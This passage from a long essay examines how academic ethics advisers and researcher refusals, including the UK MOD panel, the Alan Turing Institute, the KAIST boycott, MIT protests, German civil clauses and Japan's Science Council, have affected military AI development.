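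The panel has also seen little of the military's projects. In September 2023 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation told members about workshops it had held with three teams, one working on surveillance, one on command and control, and one on predicting where to redeploy personnel. The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2023) record that members found the real cases helpful and thought such workshops could guard against "ethics washing". They could suggest improvements but had no authority to reject a project.

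The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) credits the panel with an "instrumental" role in developing the principles and with constructive criticism of later policy, but its account of the panel doesn't identify a project that changed because of the panel's work. The report describes the ministry's progress on responsible AI as "at a formative stage". Each defense organization now has a senior officer who reports every year on whether it follows the policy, so the ministry still mostly monitors its own compliance.

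### The panel loses momentum

The panel was supposed to meet about once a quarter, or nearly twenty times by the end of 2025, but it met only eleven times. The last meeting, in December, came ten months after the previous one and had a temporary chair because the ministry had not confirmed a permanent one. Members asked to meet more often, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025).

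At that meeting the ministry asked for ideas on updating its 2022 policy. Members wanted operators to have better ways to disagree with a machine. They also wanted the ministry to consider the ethical risks of not using AI, and to present ethics as an "enabler" that lets people make decisions faster and with more confidence.

Some members had objected from the beginning to ethical principles that seemed to stand in the way. Ekelhof complained in 2021 that the draft principles read like burdens, and Whetham argued in 2022 that "principles couldn't be seen as obstacles". The campaign group Drone Wars UK replied in *Military AI MoD's timid approach to challenging ethical issues* (2023) that ethical principles are pointless if they never obstruct unethical conduct.

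The campaigners' objection is stronger than Whetham's argument, because a rule that makes every project easier doesn't prevent anything, and nobody has published an example of a British project that the principles stopped. Whetham still has a point, since an engineer who knows the rules can work without waiting for a lawyer.

The government has since focused more on speed. In June 2026 it published the letter *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence*, in which defense leaders pressed for faster adoption. According to the UK government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*, a new Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce reports directly to the head of the armed forces, and its leaders "have the authority to move quickly". The ethics panel has no comparable authority to slow adoption.

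### The Alan Turing Institute

The British government has also pressed academics to do more military work. The Alan Turing Institute is the country's publicly funded national AI institute. It did some defense research, and Taddeo held a Dstl-linked ethics fellowship there, but it was better known for work on subjects such as health and the environment.

In July 2025 Peter Kyle, the UK's science and technology secretary, wrote to the Alan Turing Institute that defense and security should be at the core of its work. He also suggested changing its leadership, according to the BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence*. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* quotes him as saying that the institute's other activity "would need to be reoriented". Employees alleged that he had threatened to withdraw its funding.

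The institute agreed in August to "step up" its defense work, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025). The Stack's *Turing Institute lines up with UK gov’s defence, security and sovereignty AI* reports that its chief executive, Jean Innes, and its chair, Douglas Gurr, wrote that they had a duty to help protect the country "at this time of national need". They also set up a working group of government officials and institute staff.

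Innes announced her resignation in early September, after staff unrest over job cuts and canceled research. Kyle lost his post in a cabinet reshuffle the same month, but Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025) found that the institute still looked set to focus on defense. Computer Weekly reported that the institute had dropped 78 projects.

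This is clearer evidence of steering than anything in the Pentagon's grant calls. A minister made a demand, and within weeks a research institute publicly accepted it. The letter may not explain all 78 closures, since the institute was already reorganizing. Kyle's defenders could also say that an elected government is entitled to set priorities for an institute it pays for, particularly during a war in Europe.

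The effect on ethics advice is unknown. Researchers at an institute that depends on defense money may become more careful about criticizing the ministry, but there is no published evidence that any did. Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reports that an academic review in November 2026 found the institute on the right trajectory after its turbulent period. Progress on value for money does not show whether the institute's ethicists can speak freely.

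### Australia's checklists

Australian researchers gave engineers practical tools before the British ministry did. In 2019 defense officials and scientists held a three-day workshop in Canberra with about a hundred people from the military, universities and industry. Kate Devitt, Michael Gan, Jason Scholz and Robert Bolia reported the results in *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (2020). Devitt was a philosopher at a government-funded center for research on autonomous military systems and also had university ties.

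The report contains a checklist for developers that covers which decisions the AI will support, how it will work with its operators and how misuse will be prevented. Developers then list the ethical risks in a table, along with who is responsible for each one. For riskier projects, the report recommends that the contractor prepare a longer legal and ethical plan for the military. The report is public but states that it is not official government policy.

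At least one project, Athena AI, used this approach. Athena is software that helps soldiers identify people and objects they must not attack, such as hospitals. In 2022, Tara Roberson and colleagues described how its developers had worked with ethicists and lawyers while building it. This gave those advisers closer access to a real weapons-related project than the British panel ever had. However, Roberson's co-authors included the head of the company that made Athena and two people who had written the 2020 report, so their paper is not an independent assessment. The Department of Defence has not published a count of other projects that used the checklists.

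The Australian Department of Defence adopted an official AI policy only in March 2026. Its *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* applies to AI at every stage from research to retirement, in combat and in the office. When one officer takes over responsibility for a system from another, the department must document the change. Defence Connect's *ADF outlines its AI responsibilities as it weighs up benefits* lists the policy's main values as accountability, bias and harm mitigation, explainability, reliability and security, and a human-centric approach.

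These values are much closer to Britain's five principles than to the 2020 report, which organized its advice under responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability. "Bias and harm mitigation" is the exact name of a British principle. The Australian academics may have prepared officials to accept a policy of this kind, but the list suggests that the officials modeled their wording on the British government's.

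### France and Germany

France's defense ethics committee gives formal opinions, usually when the minister of the armed forces asks for one. Florence Parly, then the minister, set it up in January 2020 with eighteen members, including officers, lawyers, doctors and academics. The minister appoints them, so they are no more independent of the government than the British panel. But the committee publishes its main opinions in full, so outsiders can compare its advice with what the government does.

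In April 2021 the committee published an opinion on autonomous weapons, the subject that British officials had kept from their panel. The committee said France should not use fully autonomous weapons, which could change their own rules or mission without human approval. It thought France could, under certain conditions, develop partially autonomous weapons, which could carry out some tasks by themselves, including attacks, within limits that a commander had set.

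The ban changed little, because Parly had already promised in 2019 that France would not let a fully autonomous machine decide whom to kill. The second category mattered more, because it gave the government an ethical argument for weapons it might want. French diplomats later used the same distinction in United Nations talks, where France and several other European countries proposed outlawing the first category and regulating the second. The committee probably helped shape France's diplomatic position, but no one has shown that it changed a French weapon.

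Germany's best-known forum covers a single weapons program, the Future Combat Air System, which was a plan by Germany, France and Spain to build a fighter jet that would fly with a group of drones. The aircraft maker Airbus and a Fraunhofer institute that does research for the German military set up the forum in 2019 to discuss the responsible use of technology in the program. Wolfgang Koch, the institute's chief scientist and a professor at the University of Bonn, helped lead the forum, which included academics, officials and church representatives. It published summaries of its meetings online.

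The organizers had an obvious interest in building the aircraft, but they also knew its design and could bring their own engineers to the discussion. In one exercise, participants applied a European Union checklist for trustworthy AI to missions the system might fly. Koch's institute also worked on a demonstrator that let people try AI-assisted targeting and see where it went wrong. This is a good way to find problems early. But the partners never expected the aircraft to enter service before about 2040, so there is no finished system to examine for the forum's influence, and the forum has not published any example of a requirement that Airbus changed on its advice.

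A ministry or a contractor chose all of these advisers, so independence does not explain which of them had an effect. Timing seems to have mattered more. The British panel changed principles that officials were still drafting, and the French committee answered a question while diplomats were still working out their position. Advisers can claim little credit for the British directive and the Australian policy, because officials settled those texts elsewhere. Publishing advice helps outsiders trace its effects but does not oblige anyone to follow it.

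### An international commission

Governments have also asked for expert advice through a series of summits on responsible military AI, which began in The Hague in 2023. At the first summit, the Netherlands announced a Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain. Byung-se Yun, a former South Korean foreign minister, chaired it, and a think tank in The Hague provided its staff. Its experts included university researchers and former officials and officers. No single army appointed them, which made them more independent than the national advisers, but they had no right to inspect anyone's programs.

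The commission published its report, *Responsible by Design*, in September 2025. It urged governments to build legal and ethical requirements into military AI from the first stages of design, and to keep people responsible for its use.

Governments had a chance to act on the report at the third summit, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries there endorsed the summit's declaration, a list of nonbinding commitments. Those 35 included Britain, France, Germany and the Netherlands. Many of these governments already had similar principles, so their signatures don't show that the commission persuaded them. The United States and China didn't sign, though both were among the about sixty countries that had endorsed the first summit's statement in 2023, before the commission started work.

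## What has refusal achieved since 2018?

Some researchers try to influence military AI by withholding their work, their collaboration or their university's name. Many would refuse even if it changed nothing. But the best-known refusals since 2018 came with demands, so we can compare what people asked for with what they got.

### The KAIST boycott

In February 2018 KAIST, South Korea's leading science university, opened a center for AI and defense with the arms maker Hanwha Systems. The Korea Times reported in *Hanwha, KAIST to develop AI weapons* (2018) that the two were joining a global competition to develop autonomous arms. The defense news site C4Defence listed four projects: a command system, navigation for an uncrewed submarine, an aviation training system, and object-tracking software. Twenty-five KAIST researchers would take part, and Hanwha hoped to finish by the end of the year.

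Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, privately asked KAIST in early March what the center would do. When he got no assurance, he organized a boycott. In the *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018), he and his co-signers said they would not visit KAIST, host its visitors or contribute to its research. They would end the boycott if its president promised that the center would not develop "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control". The organizers counted 56 signatories from 30 countries, including Lucy Suchman and two pioneers of deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

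The organizers announced the boycott on April 4, and Shin answered within about a day. In his reply, reproduced in *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* (Conn, 2018), he denied "any intention to engage in development of lethal autonomous weapons systems" and promised that KAIST would not conduct "any research activities counter to human dignity", including "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful ...". The signatories ended the boycott on April 9.

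Walsh told New Atlas (2018) that the boycott had been "an overnight success". It worked so fast partly because KAIST gave up very little by making the promise. The university could keep the center, its partner and all four projects. During the boycott it said it would keep working with Hanwha and continue its defense research, as Park (2018) reported in *Global AI experts boycott KAIST over 'killer robots'*. Walsh had not asked it to stop that research. He thought some military uses of AI were legitimate, and gave clearing minefields as an example in Times Higher Education's *Korean university 'killer robots' boycott called off* (2018).

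KAIST's military work then grew. It signed an agreement with the navy six weeks after the boycott ended and opened an army AI center the next March, according to KAIST's *History of Institute for Security Convergence*. In 2019 KAIST also won a seven-year project to run a defense AI center and a six-year project on groups of uncrewed vehicles, the latter worth 3.6 billion won (about $3 million). Hanwha also returned to KAIST. Its aerospace company opened a laboratory there in 2023 to develop self-driving military vehicles for rough ground, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Aero Partners with KAIST to Develop Autonomous Driving Technology*.

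Two agreements from July 2025 come closer to what the boycotters feared. In one, KAIST and the missile maker LIG Nex1 planned a center for autonomous defense systems. According to The Asia Business Daily's *KAIST and LIG Nex1 to Collaborate*, they were already working together on swarms, interception, and combat that combines crewed and uncrewed vehicles. In the other, KAIST and more than ten partners agreed to work with Hanwha Systems on AI for air defense. The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Systems Forms Academia-Industry Partnership for "Sovereign AI" Development* reported that the company wanted software to help commanders choose weapons.

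None of these announcements describes a weapon without human control, so KAIST may have kept its promise. But Shin did not define "meaningful", and the boycotters did not ask for inspections. There is also little public record of what the original center built. The boycotters therefore can't show that they prevented a weapon, especially since KAIST said it had never planned one.

The researchers who announced a boycott of KAIST in 2018 got the wording they wanted when the university's president pledged not to develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control." A year later, though, the Defense Innovation Board kept the Pentagon's looser phrase, "appropriate" human judgment. A KAIST engineer who is asked to remove human control from a weapon can at least cite the former president's pledge.

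### MIT and the Israeli defense ministry

After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023 and Israel went to war in Gaza, students at many American universities demanded that their schools sell investments linked to Israel. At MIT they also wanted to stop research funded by Israel's defense ministry, the only foreign military that sponsored research there.

The sums were small. A coalition of student and faculty groups counted more than $3.7 million since 2015, according to The Intercept's *MIT Shuts Down Internal Grant Database* (2025). The chancellor's office said in May 2024 that three contracts were active, worth $180,000 in total. That October, a guest column in the student newspaper, The Tech (2024), put the current budget for such contracts at $1.6 million, or about 0.03% of MIT's research money. The $180,000 and $1.6 million figures probably count different things, such as one year's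 funding and the full value of a multi-year contract.

The protesters demanded that MIT end the contracts at once and support any graduate students who lost their funding as a result. In April 2024 members of the graduate student union voted overwhelmingly for MIT to cut its research ties with the Israeli military.

The protesters argued that the projects, which included underwater surveillance and algorithms for coordinating swarms of robots, could help Israel fight in Gaza and blockade its coast. They also argued that a partnership with MIT improves the ministry's reputation. Their case was helped by the small size of the grants, which MIT could easily replace. According to the guest column, the grants made up about 1% of the budget of each laboratory that received them.

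They also pointed out that MIT had cut ties over human rights before. It ended a partnership with the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2020, after Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, and withdrew from a Russian institute the day after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

MIT's main defense was academic freedom. Individual professors had applied for the grants and followed the law and MIT's rules, and the chancellor's office said there were "compelling reasons" not to overrule them. The president, Sally Kornbluth, told the campus in *An update* (Kornbluth, 2024) that MIT had explained its "bedrock commitment to academic freedom" to the protesters. The principle protects all unpopular researchers, because if administrators can cancel a lawful grant when many students object to the sponsor, they can also cancel a study that donors or politicians dislike. This was a realistic worry by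 2025, when the federal government was canceling grants on subjects it disapproved of.

MIT also said it does not let sponsors keep research proposals secret. Researchers anywhere can use published work, and an algorithm that coordinates drones might also coordinate rescue robots. In July 2025 Kornbluth complained of "willful mischaracterizations" and denied that one professor's research was designed for conflict.

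MIT's leaders can also appeal to national service. MIT's *Updates from campus* (2023) describes the institute's work as "essential to the nation's security". That argument fits American military research better than Israeli military research, but Israel is an American ally, and some of the ministry's money for MIT came from the Pentagon.

Administrators also felt responsible for the people protesters named. One was Daniela Rus, who had been on the Defense Innovation Board when it wrote the AI principles. Her laboratory took ministry money for research on groups of robots. The Algemeiner's *MIT Jewish Alumni Group Urges Action on Campus Antisemitism After Smear Campaign* reports that the coalition put up "Wanted" posters showing her face. The Tech retracted an opinion article about her research, citing growing hostility toward her and the laboratory.

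The academic freedom argument is good, but MIT did not apply it consistently. Some alumni objected in The Tech (2024) that the administration wrote as if it had no choice. MIT could reply that it had made the Russian agreement itself, while professors had sought the Israeli grants. But MIT also gives individual projects with Saudi or Chinese funding a special review for human rights risks. It could have reviewed the Israeli grants the same way without giving students a veto.

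MIT did not end the contracts, but in the summer of 2025 one of its professors, the civil engineer Markus Buehler, withdrew from an Israeli military grant. He did so shortly after a student group publicized it on Instagram, according to The Intercept's *MIT Professor Cancels Israeli Military Grant After Student Pressure* (2025). The timing suggests that the publicity mattered. A postdoctoral researcher in the campaign called it one of the only known cases in which student pressure had ended such a tie.

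The campaign also led MIT to publish less about its funding. Students had found the contracts in an internal database, and MIT restricted access to it twice. MIT also stopped publishing its annual list of research sponsors, and said this brought its reports into line with federal requirements. The Intercept reported that by September 2025, campaigners said they had no way left to see who paid for research at MIT. These changes make the next campaign harder, and are the opposite of what Quantum Scientists for Disarmament want, which is a public database.

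A campaign against Boeing at the University of Washington achieved even less. Boeing makes military aircraft and had given the university $10 million toward a new engineering building. In May 2024 students took down a protest camp after the university agreed to several requests, including scholarships for students from Gaza, but the university would not cut ties with Boeing. A year later protesters occupied the new building and demanded that the university return Boeing's money. Police arrested about thirty people. The university suspended 21 students and kept its ties with the company.

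Some European universities have gone further. The Université catholique de Louvain in Belgium adopted an ethical charter in December 2024 and now reviews all its international collaborations. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (Altmann, Amaldi et al., 2025) reports that the university stops any that could have military uses and involve partners in countries with serious human rights problems. The countries currently listed are Iran, Israel and Russia. Such a standing rule addresses one of MIT's worries, because administrators don't have to judge each sponsor in the middle of a protest.

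### Civil clauses in Germany

A civil clause is a university's written commitment to do research only for civilian or peaceful purposes. More than 70 German universities and research institutions have one. The first dates from 1946, when the Technical University of Berlin opened under Allied occupation. Its predecessor had worked on Germany's V-2 rockets, and the Allies banned military research at the new university. The university reaffirmed the rule in 1991. Most later clauses came from long debates among staff and students, and students at Frankfurt voted on their university's clause.

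A clause works best against research with an obvious military sponsor or purpose. If an arms maker offers a professor money to improve a missile's guidance, the university can refuse the money without a new debate. Younger researchers benefit most, because they can refuse a project by pointing to the rule instead of arguing with their supervisor.

Research with both civilian and military uses is much harder to stop. Suppose a car company pays a laboratory to develop a method for recognizing pedestrians in poor light. The clause allows the project because its purpose is civilian. The laboratory publishes the method, and a drone maker uses it to find soldiers. The university could have prevented this only by keeping the method secret or not developing it. A strict clause could also block useful work, such as a defense ministry's project on treating burns.

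The effect of a university's refusal also depends on which work it covers. A nuclear research center in Karlsruhe has had to work for peaceful purposes since 1956. When it merged with the local university in 2009, the rule still applied to the former center's work but not to the university's, so two researchers at the same institution could be under different rules.

A committee set up by Germany's main research funder and its national academy of sciences considers civil clauses too narrow to deal with dual use, since a civilian project can also produce something dangerous. It prefers ethics commissions that advise researchers case by case. It also warns that some clauses may violate the German constitution, which protects freedom of research. Altmann and colleagues reply that researchers aren't free either if a shortage of civilian money pushes them into military work.

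Both sides have a point, because a clause limits professors who want military grants and protects those who don't. An ethics commission is better at spotting dangerous civilian projects, but it can't refuse a contract if it can only advise.

Governments have begun to oppose refusal. In 2024 Bavaria passed a law that pushes its universities to cooperate with the German army and bans civil clauses. Bavaria's universities reportedly had none, so the law was mainly a precaution. Opponents, including a teachers' union, challenged it in the state's constitutional court in 2025.

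The same pressure has reached institutions outside Bavaria. DESY, a large physics laboratory in Hamburg, commits itself to peaceful research. In June 2024 its directors asked whether that commitment was still appropriate, and opponents soon launched a petition. In Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, the government had effectively barred public money for military research at civilian institutions since the 1990s. It relaxed the rule in 2018 to allow research that did not support offensive weapons, and has since loosened it again.

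### Japan's scientists and defense money

The Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scientists, pledged in 1950 and again in 1967 never to take part in research for war. The Ministry of Defense began funding university research directly in 2015, when it created a program for technologies that might be useful in military equipment.

The council responded in March 2017 by reaffirming its earlier pledges. It said that the program had "many problems" because the government intervened in the research, and it wanted more money for civilian fields, in which scientists could work independently and publish freely. The council cannot give universities orders, but it asked them to review applications to the program themselves. Kyoto University announced in 2018 that it would do no military research. Hokkaido University gave up a grant for research on reducing the drag on ships' hulls,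 citing the council's statement.

Applications from universities fell sharply, according to the defense agency that runs the program.

| Year | Program budget | From universities | From public research institutes | From companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | ¥0.3 billion | 58 | 22 | 29 |
| 2016 | ¥0.6 billion | 23 | 11 | 10 |
| 2017 | ¥11 billion | 22 | 27 | 55 |
| 2018 | ¥10.1 billion | 12 | 12 | 49 |

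The biggest fall in university applications, in 2016, came before the statement. Companies and public institutes also applied less that year, probably because the program had rejected more than 90% of the first applicants. The 2017 figures are better evidence, because the budget grew about eighteenfold and companies sent in more than five times as many applications as in 2016, while universities sent in one fewer.

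The council's statement, the debate before it and the rules that universities then adopted were probably part of the reason. Universities stayed partly involved in the program, since their researchers could still join projects led by companies.

The effect lasted for several years and then faded. Universities submitted 44 applications in 2024 and more than 120 in 2025. By then Japan's government was much more worried about China and North Korea, and civilian research money was scarce. The council had also softened its position, telling the government in 2022 that nobody could simply divide research into work with military uses and work without them.

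Of these refusals, Japan's had the largest measurable effect on what academics did. It shows that a norm with no legal force can keep many researchers away from a large amount of money. But the norm depended on scientists continuing to believe in it, and younger scientists, who had fewer other sources of funding, had more reason to doubt it.

### Refusing, or setting boundaries

Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia would like many more researchers to refuse. They call AI researchers "implicated" in the harm AI weapons do, because the military's interest in AI helps pay for researchers' grants, salaries and travel. They borrow the term from the scholar Michael Rothberg and do not mean it as blame. They want researchers to notice what they contribute and to use whatever power they have to change it.

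This explains why someone might refuse a grant even if the military would hardly notice. But a researcher who turns down Pentagon money and publishes a better way to track objects is still implicated, because the work helps anyone who builds targeting software. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia accept that the position is complicated, and they recommend collective action as well as individual refusal. They say a campaign by Microsoft's employees helped make the company reduce its ties with the Israeli military.

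Their advice is to look for other money, such as civilian government grants, foundations and even crowdfunding. That may work for a theorist who needs only a laptop and one student, but it is much less realistic for a robotics laboratory. Quantum Scientists for Disarmament admit that many researchers have few other choices.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues want researchers to help write the rules for AI weapons but don't want the military to absorb universities. They complain that many institutions once had public policies on military work and quietly moved away from them. They propose that each university publish its own policy, disclose its military funding, and keep military staff, computers and money separate from civilian ones. They also say that students should not end up in classified work unless they have clearly chosen it, and that review boards could examine the military implications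 of AI projects, much as boards already review experiments on people.

Such a policy interferes less with academic freedom than a civil clause does, because it lets willing researchers work for the military. It also gives other researchers a way to stay out of that work, as Carnegie Mellon's policy on secrecy already does to some extent.

The separation would be hard to maintain in AI because the same model can serve both sides. Disclosure is more practical and would help people with very different views. A student could avoid a laboratory with military sponsors, and a professor accused of secret weapons work could show what the contract said. MIT's response to its protesters suggests that universities may not disclose much unless they are required to.

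### Would someone else do the work?

The most common objection to refusal is that the military will replace those who refuse with people with fewer scruples. This combines two predictions: the work will go on, and the people doing it will be less careful.

The first prediction has mostly come true. In Japan, companies applied for the money that universities avoided. Germany does much of its military research at separate institutes, so a civil clause mostly moves the work elsewhere. MIT gave up its missile guidance laboratory after the protests of 1969, with a similar result. If MIT had canceled all its Israeli contracts, the ministry could have spent the money at Israeli universities, which already do military research.

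Even so, replacing researchers takes time, and some are hard to replace. A professor who is one of five experts on a technique can delay a project by refusing, but one of five thousand probably can't. None of these campaigns recorded a delay, but most concerned small grants or early research, where a delay would be hard to see.

Much less evidence supports the second prediction. Nobody has compared the scruples of Japanese company engineers with those of the professors who declined to take part. Companies have less reason than professors to publish, so outsiders may learn less about the work, which would be a loss even if the engineers are just as conscientious.

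The prediction is most plausible when the person who refuses had the job of making a weapon safer. If a researcher who tests whether drones endanger bystanders resigns, the job may go to someone who asks fewer questions, or stay unfilled. The refusals at KAIST, at MIT and in Japan don't show whether this happens, because they didn't involve people in such jobs.

The KAIST boycotters withheld visits, invitations and joint research, which KAIST valued as a university with international ambitions. They didn't work for the center, and Hanwha didn't need them to build anything, so the objection is also wrong to assume that they were withholding labor. KAIST could have hired more engineers, but it could not easily have found other scientists of Hinton's or Bengio's standing to welcome its researchers.

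## Does the military need academic approval?

Unlike a university such as KAIST, an army doesn't obviously need scientists' respect. But some scholars argue that governments need scientists' approval more than they admit, and that they spend much of their research money to buy it.

Chandra Mukerji, a sociologist at the University of California, San Diego, developed this argument by studying oceanographers who depended on government grants. Some were exploring seafloor hot springs for the National Science Foundation, and others were helping the Department of Energy find out whether the ocean was a suitable place to dispose of nuclear waste. Mukerji concludes in *A Fragile Power* (1990) that the government wanted more from them than facts about the ocean.

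The government wanted a reserve of skilled scientists it could call on when needed, like the Army reserves, and cared less about what they studied in the meantime. It also wanted to use their authority. An official who plans to put nuclear waste in the ocean is more convincing if scientists have studied the plan, and even more so if those scientists seem independent. The government therefore has a good reason to leave scientists alone.

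This is the strongest form of the legitimacy argument because it can explain even academics who criticize the Pentagon while taking its money, as one critic of its grant calls did. A defender of the Pentagon might cite him as proof that its funding doesn't make researchers agree with it. Mukerji could reply that critics like him make all the other researchers the Pentagon funds look independent.

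But a theory that counts both praise and criticism as support for the government is hard to test unless it makes a prediction that could turn out wrong. One such prediction is that a government will keep paying respected scientists after it stops needing their results.

In her study of American oceanography, the historian Naomi Oreskes found that the Navy dropped projects it no longer considered useful, even when scientists insisted on their intellectual value, according to the French review site La Vie des idées (2022). *Exploring the Depths of Scientific Patronage*, a review of her book in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the Navy's research office as the field's only patron for several decades. The Navy wanted to know how sound travels underwater and how to recover sunken submarines. It used the research submarine Alvin for three years of military missions before scientists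 could use it for basic research.

Both scholars may be right about the agencies they studied. Mukerji studied two civilian agencies. An agency that wants to put nuclear waste in the ocean has to persuade the public, whereas a navy looking for submarines mostly needs methods that work. The oceanographer Andrew Dickson, reviewing *A Fragile Power*, objected that Mukerji treats "the state" as a single thing, when it is made up of groups with their own aims. The same is true of the Pentagon, where a program manager may want a working algorithm and a press officer may want a famous name.

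### What Ochigame saw at MIT

Rodrigo Ochigame made a similar charge about AI in The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019), arguing that technology companies promoted "ethical AI" to avoid legally enforceable limits, and that academics helped both the companies and the Pentagon. The article drew partly on Ochigame's 14 months as a graduate student researcher in an AI ethics group at MIT's Media Lab under its director, Joichi Ito. Ochigame left in August 2019, just after Ito admitted taking money from Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and sex offender.

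Most of what Ochigame witnessed concerned the companies. The Media Lab belonged to the Partnership on AI, a group that Google, Microsoft and other large companies had founded. In late 2018 the Partnership was drafting a statement for California officials about software that helps judges decide whom to jail before trial. Ochigame and three colleagues thought courts should not use such software at all. The draft treated the software's bias as a technical problem, and one colleague warned by email of "the risk of legitimation". They urged Ito to leave the Partnership. He stayed, although he complained to a hedge fund billionaire that its members "water down stuff we try to say".

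In January 2019 Ochigame attended a meeting between Ito and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who had helped set up the Partnership. By Ochigame's account, the two men discussed how the promotion of AI ethics had become a "whitewashing" effort, and said their intentions had been nobler at first. This is good evidence, because people seldom describe their own projects that way without a reason.

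Ochigame saw much less of the Pentagon's ethics work. Ito said he had informally advised Eric Schmidt, the chairman of the Defense Innovation Board, on which AI ethicists Schmidt's private foundation should fund. Ito once asked Ochigame's opinion of a professor who later became an expert consultant to the board. So some of the people who funded AI ethics research also chose the Pentagon's experts. But the article describes nothing from inside the board's meetings. Its claim that the principles ruled out options such as banning drones for targeted killing is based on the published text.

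Ochigame's broader inference is that talk of ethics headed off binding limits. For that to be true, somebody must have been likely to impose the limits otherwise. This was plainly the case for facial recognition. In 2019 San Francisco and three other cities banned it, while Microsoft was lobbying in Washington state for a milder law that would require tests for bias. (The bans also show that the companies' ethics campaign did not always work.)

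The Pentagon faced no comparable threat of limits. Congress was not close to banning autonomous weapons, and American diplomats were already opposing a treaty against them before the board began work on its principles. The principles may have made that position easier to defend, but the United States would almost certainly have held it without them.

### Who noticed the principles?

If academics lend the military legitimacy, they should change somebody's opinion of it. The Pentagon had hoped to win over engineers. In March 2020, weeks after it adopted its ethics principles, researchers at Georgetown's CSET began emailing a survey to about 4,000 people with AI skills at American companies, and received 160 replies. The resulting paper, *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020), takes both halves of its title from the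 replies.

Of those who answered the main question, 38% felt positive about working on an AI project with Pentagon funding, nearly 40% were neutral and less than a quarter were negative. The response rate was only 4%, and those who replied may have had different views from those who didn't. Still, the results don't suggest widespread opposition within the profession.

The ethics principles can't have had much to do with this, because 67% of the people asked about them were not at all familiar with them and so couldn't have been reassured. The survey came early, so awareness may have grown later. But despite the board's long consultation, most of the engineers it hoped to reach had apparently not heard of the principles at that point.

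Aiken and colleagues also gave respondents a link to the principles and asked whether the Pentagon's adoption of them affected their willingness to work there. Over half said it made no difference. Nearly all the others said they were now more willing. So the principles could make some people more willing to work for the Pentagon if it got them to read the text, though the survey measured only what people said.

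Defenders of the legitimacy thesis might say that the principles worked indirectly, because the executives who decide whether a company bids for a contract could have used them to calm their staff. But some executives did not need them. In 2018, before the board had drafted any principles, Microsoft said it would bid for a huge Pentagon cloud contract, and it stood by the decision when employees objected.

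Respondents cared more about the purpose of the work. They most often said that a global benefit, such as humanitarian relief, would make them more willing to do it. Just over 40% chose defensive projects, and similar numbers chose stronger commitments to safety or to reducing privacy and bias risks. Aiken and colleagues also described different contracts to different people. Of those asked about predicting extreme weather for American disaster relief, 86% were willing to work on the project, compared with 42% of those asked about building augmented reality headsets for American soldiers in combat. About twenty people saw each description, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the gap is very large.

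A majority also said they would be more willing if the money was only for basic research. If Widder and colleagues are right that scientists take comfort in that label, the Pentagon may get more legitimacy from how it describes its grants than from its ethics advisers.

Other surveys also found that opposition depended on the kind of military work. Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 AI researchers in 2019 and found that they had little trust in national militaries. The researchers overwhelmingly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons but objected less to work on military logistics. In 2022 RAND, a research organization that does a lot of work for the Pentagon, reported that software engineers at big Silicon Valley companies accepted many military uses of AI, but that about a third were uncomfortable with lethal ones. By then, official ethics principles had been in place for two years.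 Nobody surveyed the same people before and after the principles were adopted, so the surveys can't rule out that they reduced the discomfort slightly.

The general public already trusts the military, so a professor's endorsement is unlikely to add much. Aiken and colleagues cite a 2018 survey in which Americans had the most confidence in university researchers to develop AI in the public interest, with the US military a close second. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 62% of Americans had a lot of confidence in the military, compared with 42% for higher education.

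People can trust an army and still dislike one of its weapons. In a 2021 Ipsos poll, 61% of adults across 28 countries opposed lethal autonomous weapons. Academic approval might be more useful to the Pentagon on such weapons, but no published survey has tested whether people are more willing to accept them after hearing that professors helped write the rules.

AI professionals may be the group most open to academic influence. In the Georgetown survey, over three quarters of them trusted academia to develop AI in the public interest, while only a minority trusted the military to do so. Professors' backing could therefore carry weight with them, but most respondents didn't know about the best-known case in which professors had given it.

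### JASON loses its sponsor and gets it back

If the Pentagon values academic approval, we would expect it to tolerate some unwelcome advice to keep it. But it has twice fallen out with JASON, the group of academic advisers that designed the sensor barrier in Vietnam.

In 2002 DARPA, which oversaw JASON at the time, tried to choose the group's new members, and JASON refused. Physics World's *Last-minute intervention saves JASON government advisory panel from closure* (2019) reports that a change of management settled the dispute. The nonprofit MITRE took over running the group and answered directly to the Pentagon's head of research.

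In the dispute over JASON's membership, DARPA seems to have wanted different advice, or at least different people giving it. If it had wanted JASON only for its reputation, it would have had little reason to interfere, since choosing the members would have made the group look less independent.

The second dispute nearly ended JASON. By 2019 MITRE ran the group under a five-year contract that let any federal agency order a study. The Pentagon asked for bids on a similar contract to replace it when it expired on March 31, but canceled the request on March 28. Washington Headquarters Services' *Cancelation of Solicitation number HQ0034-19-R-0011* (2019), a letter to MITRE, explained that the Pentagon's research office now needed only one study, so another such contract made no economic sense.

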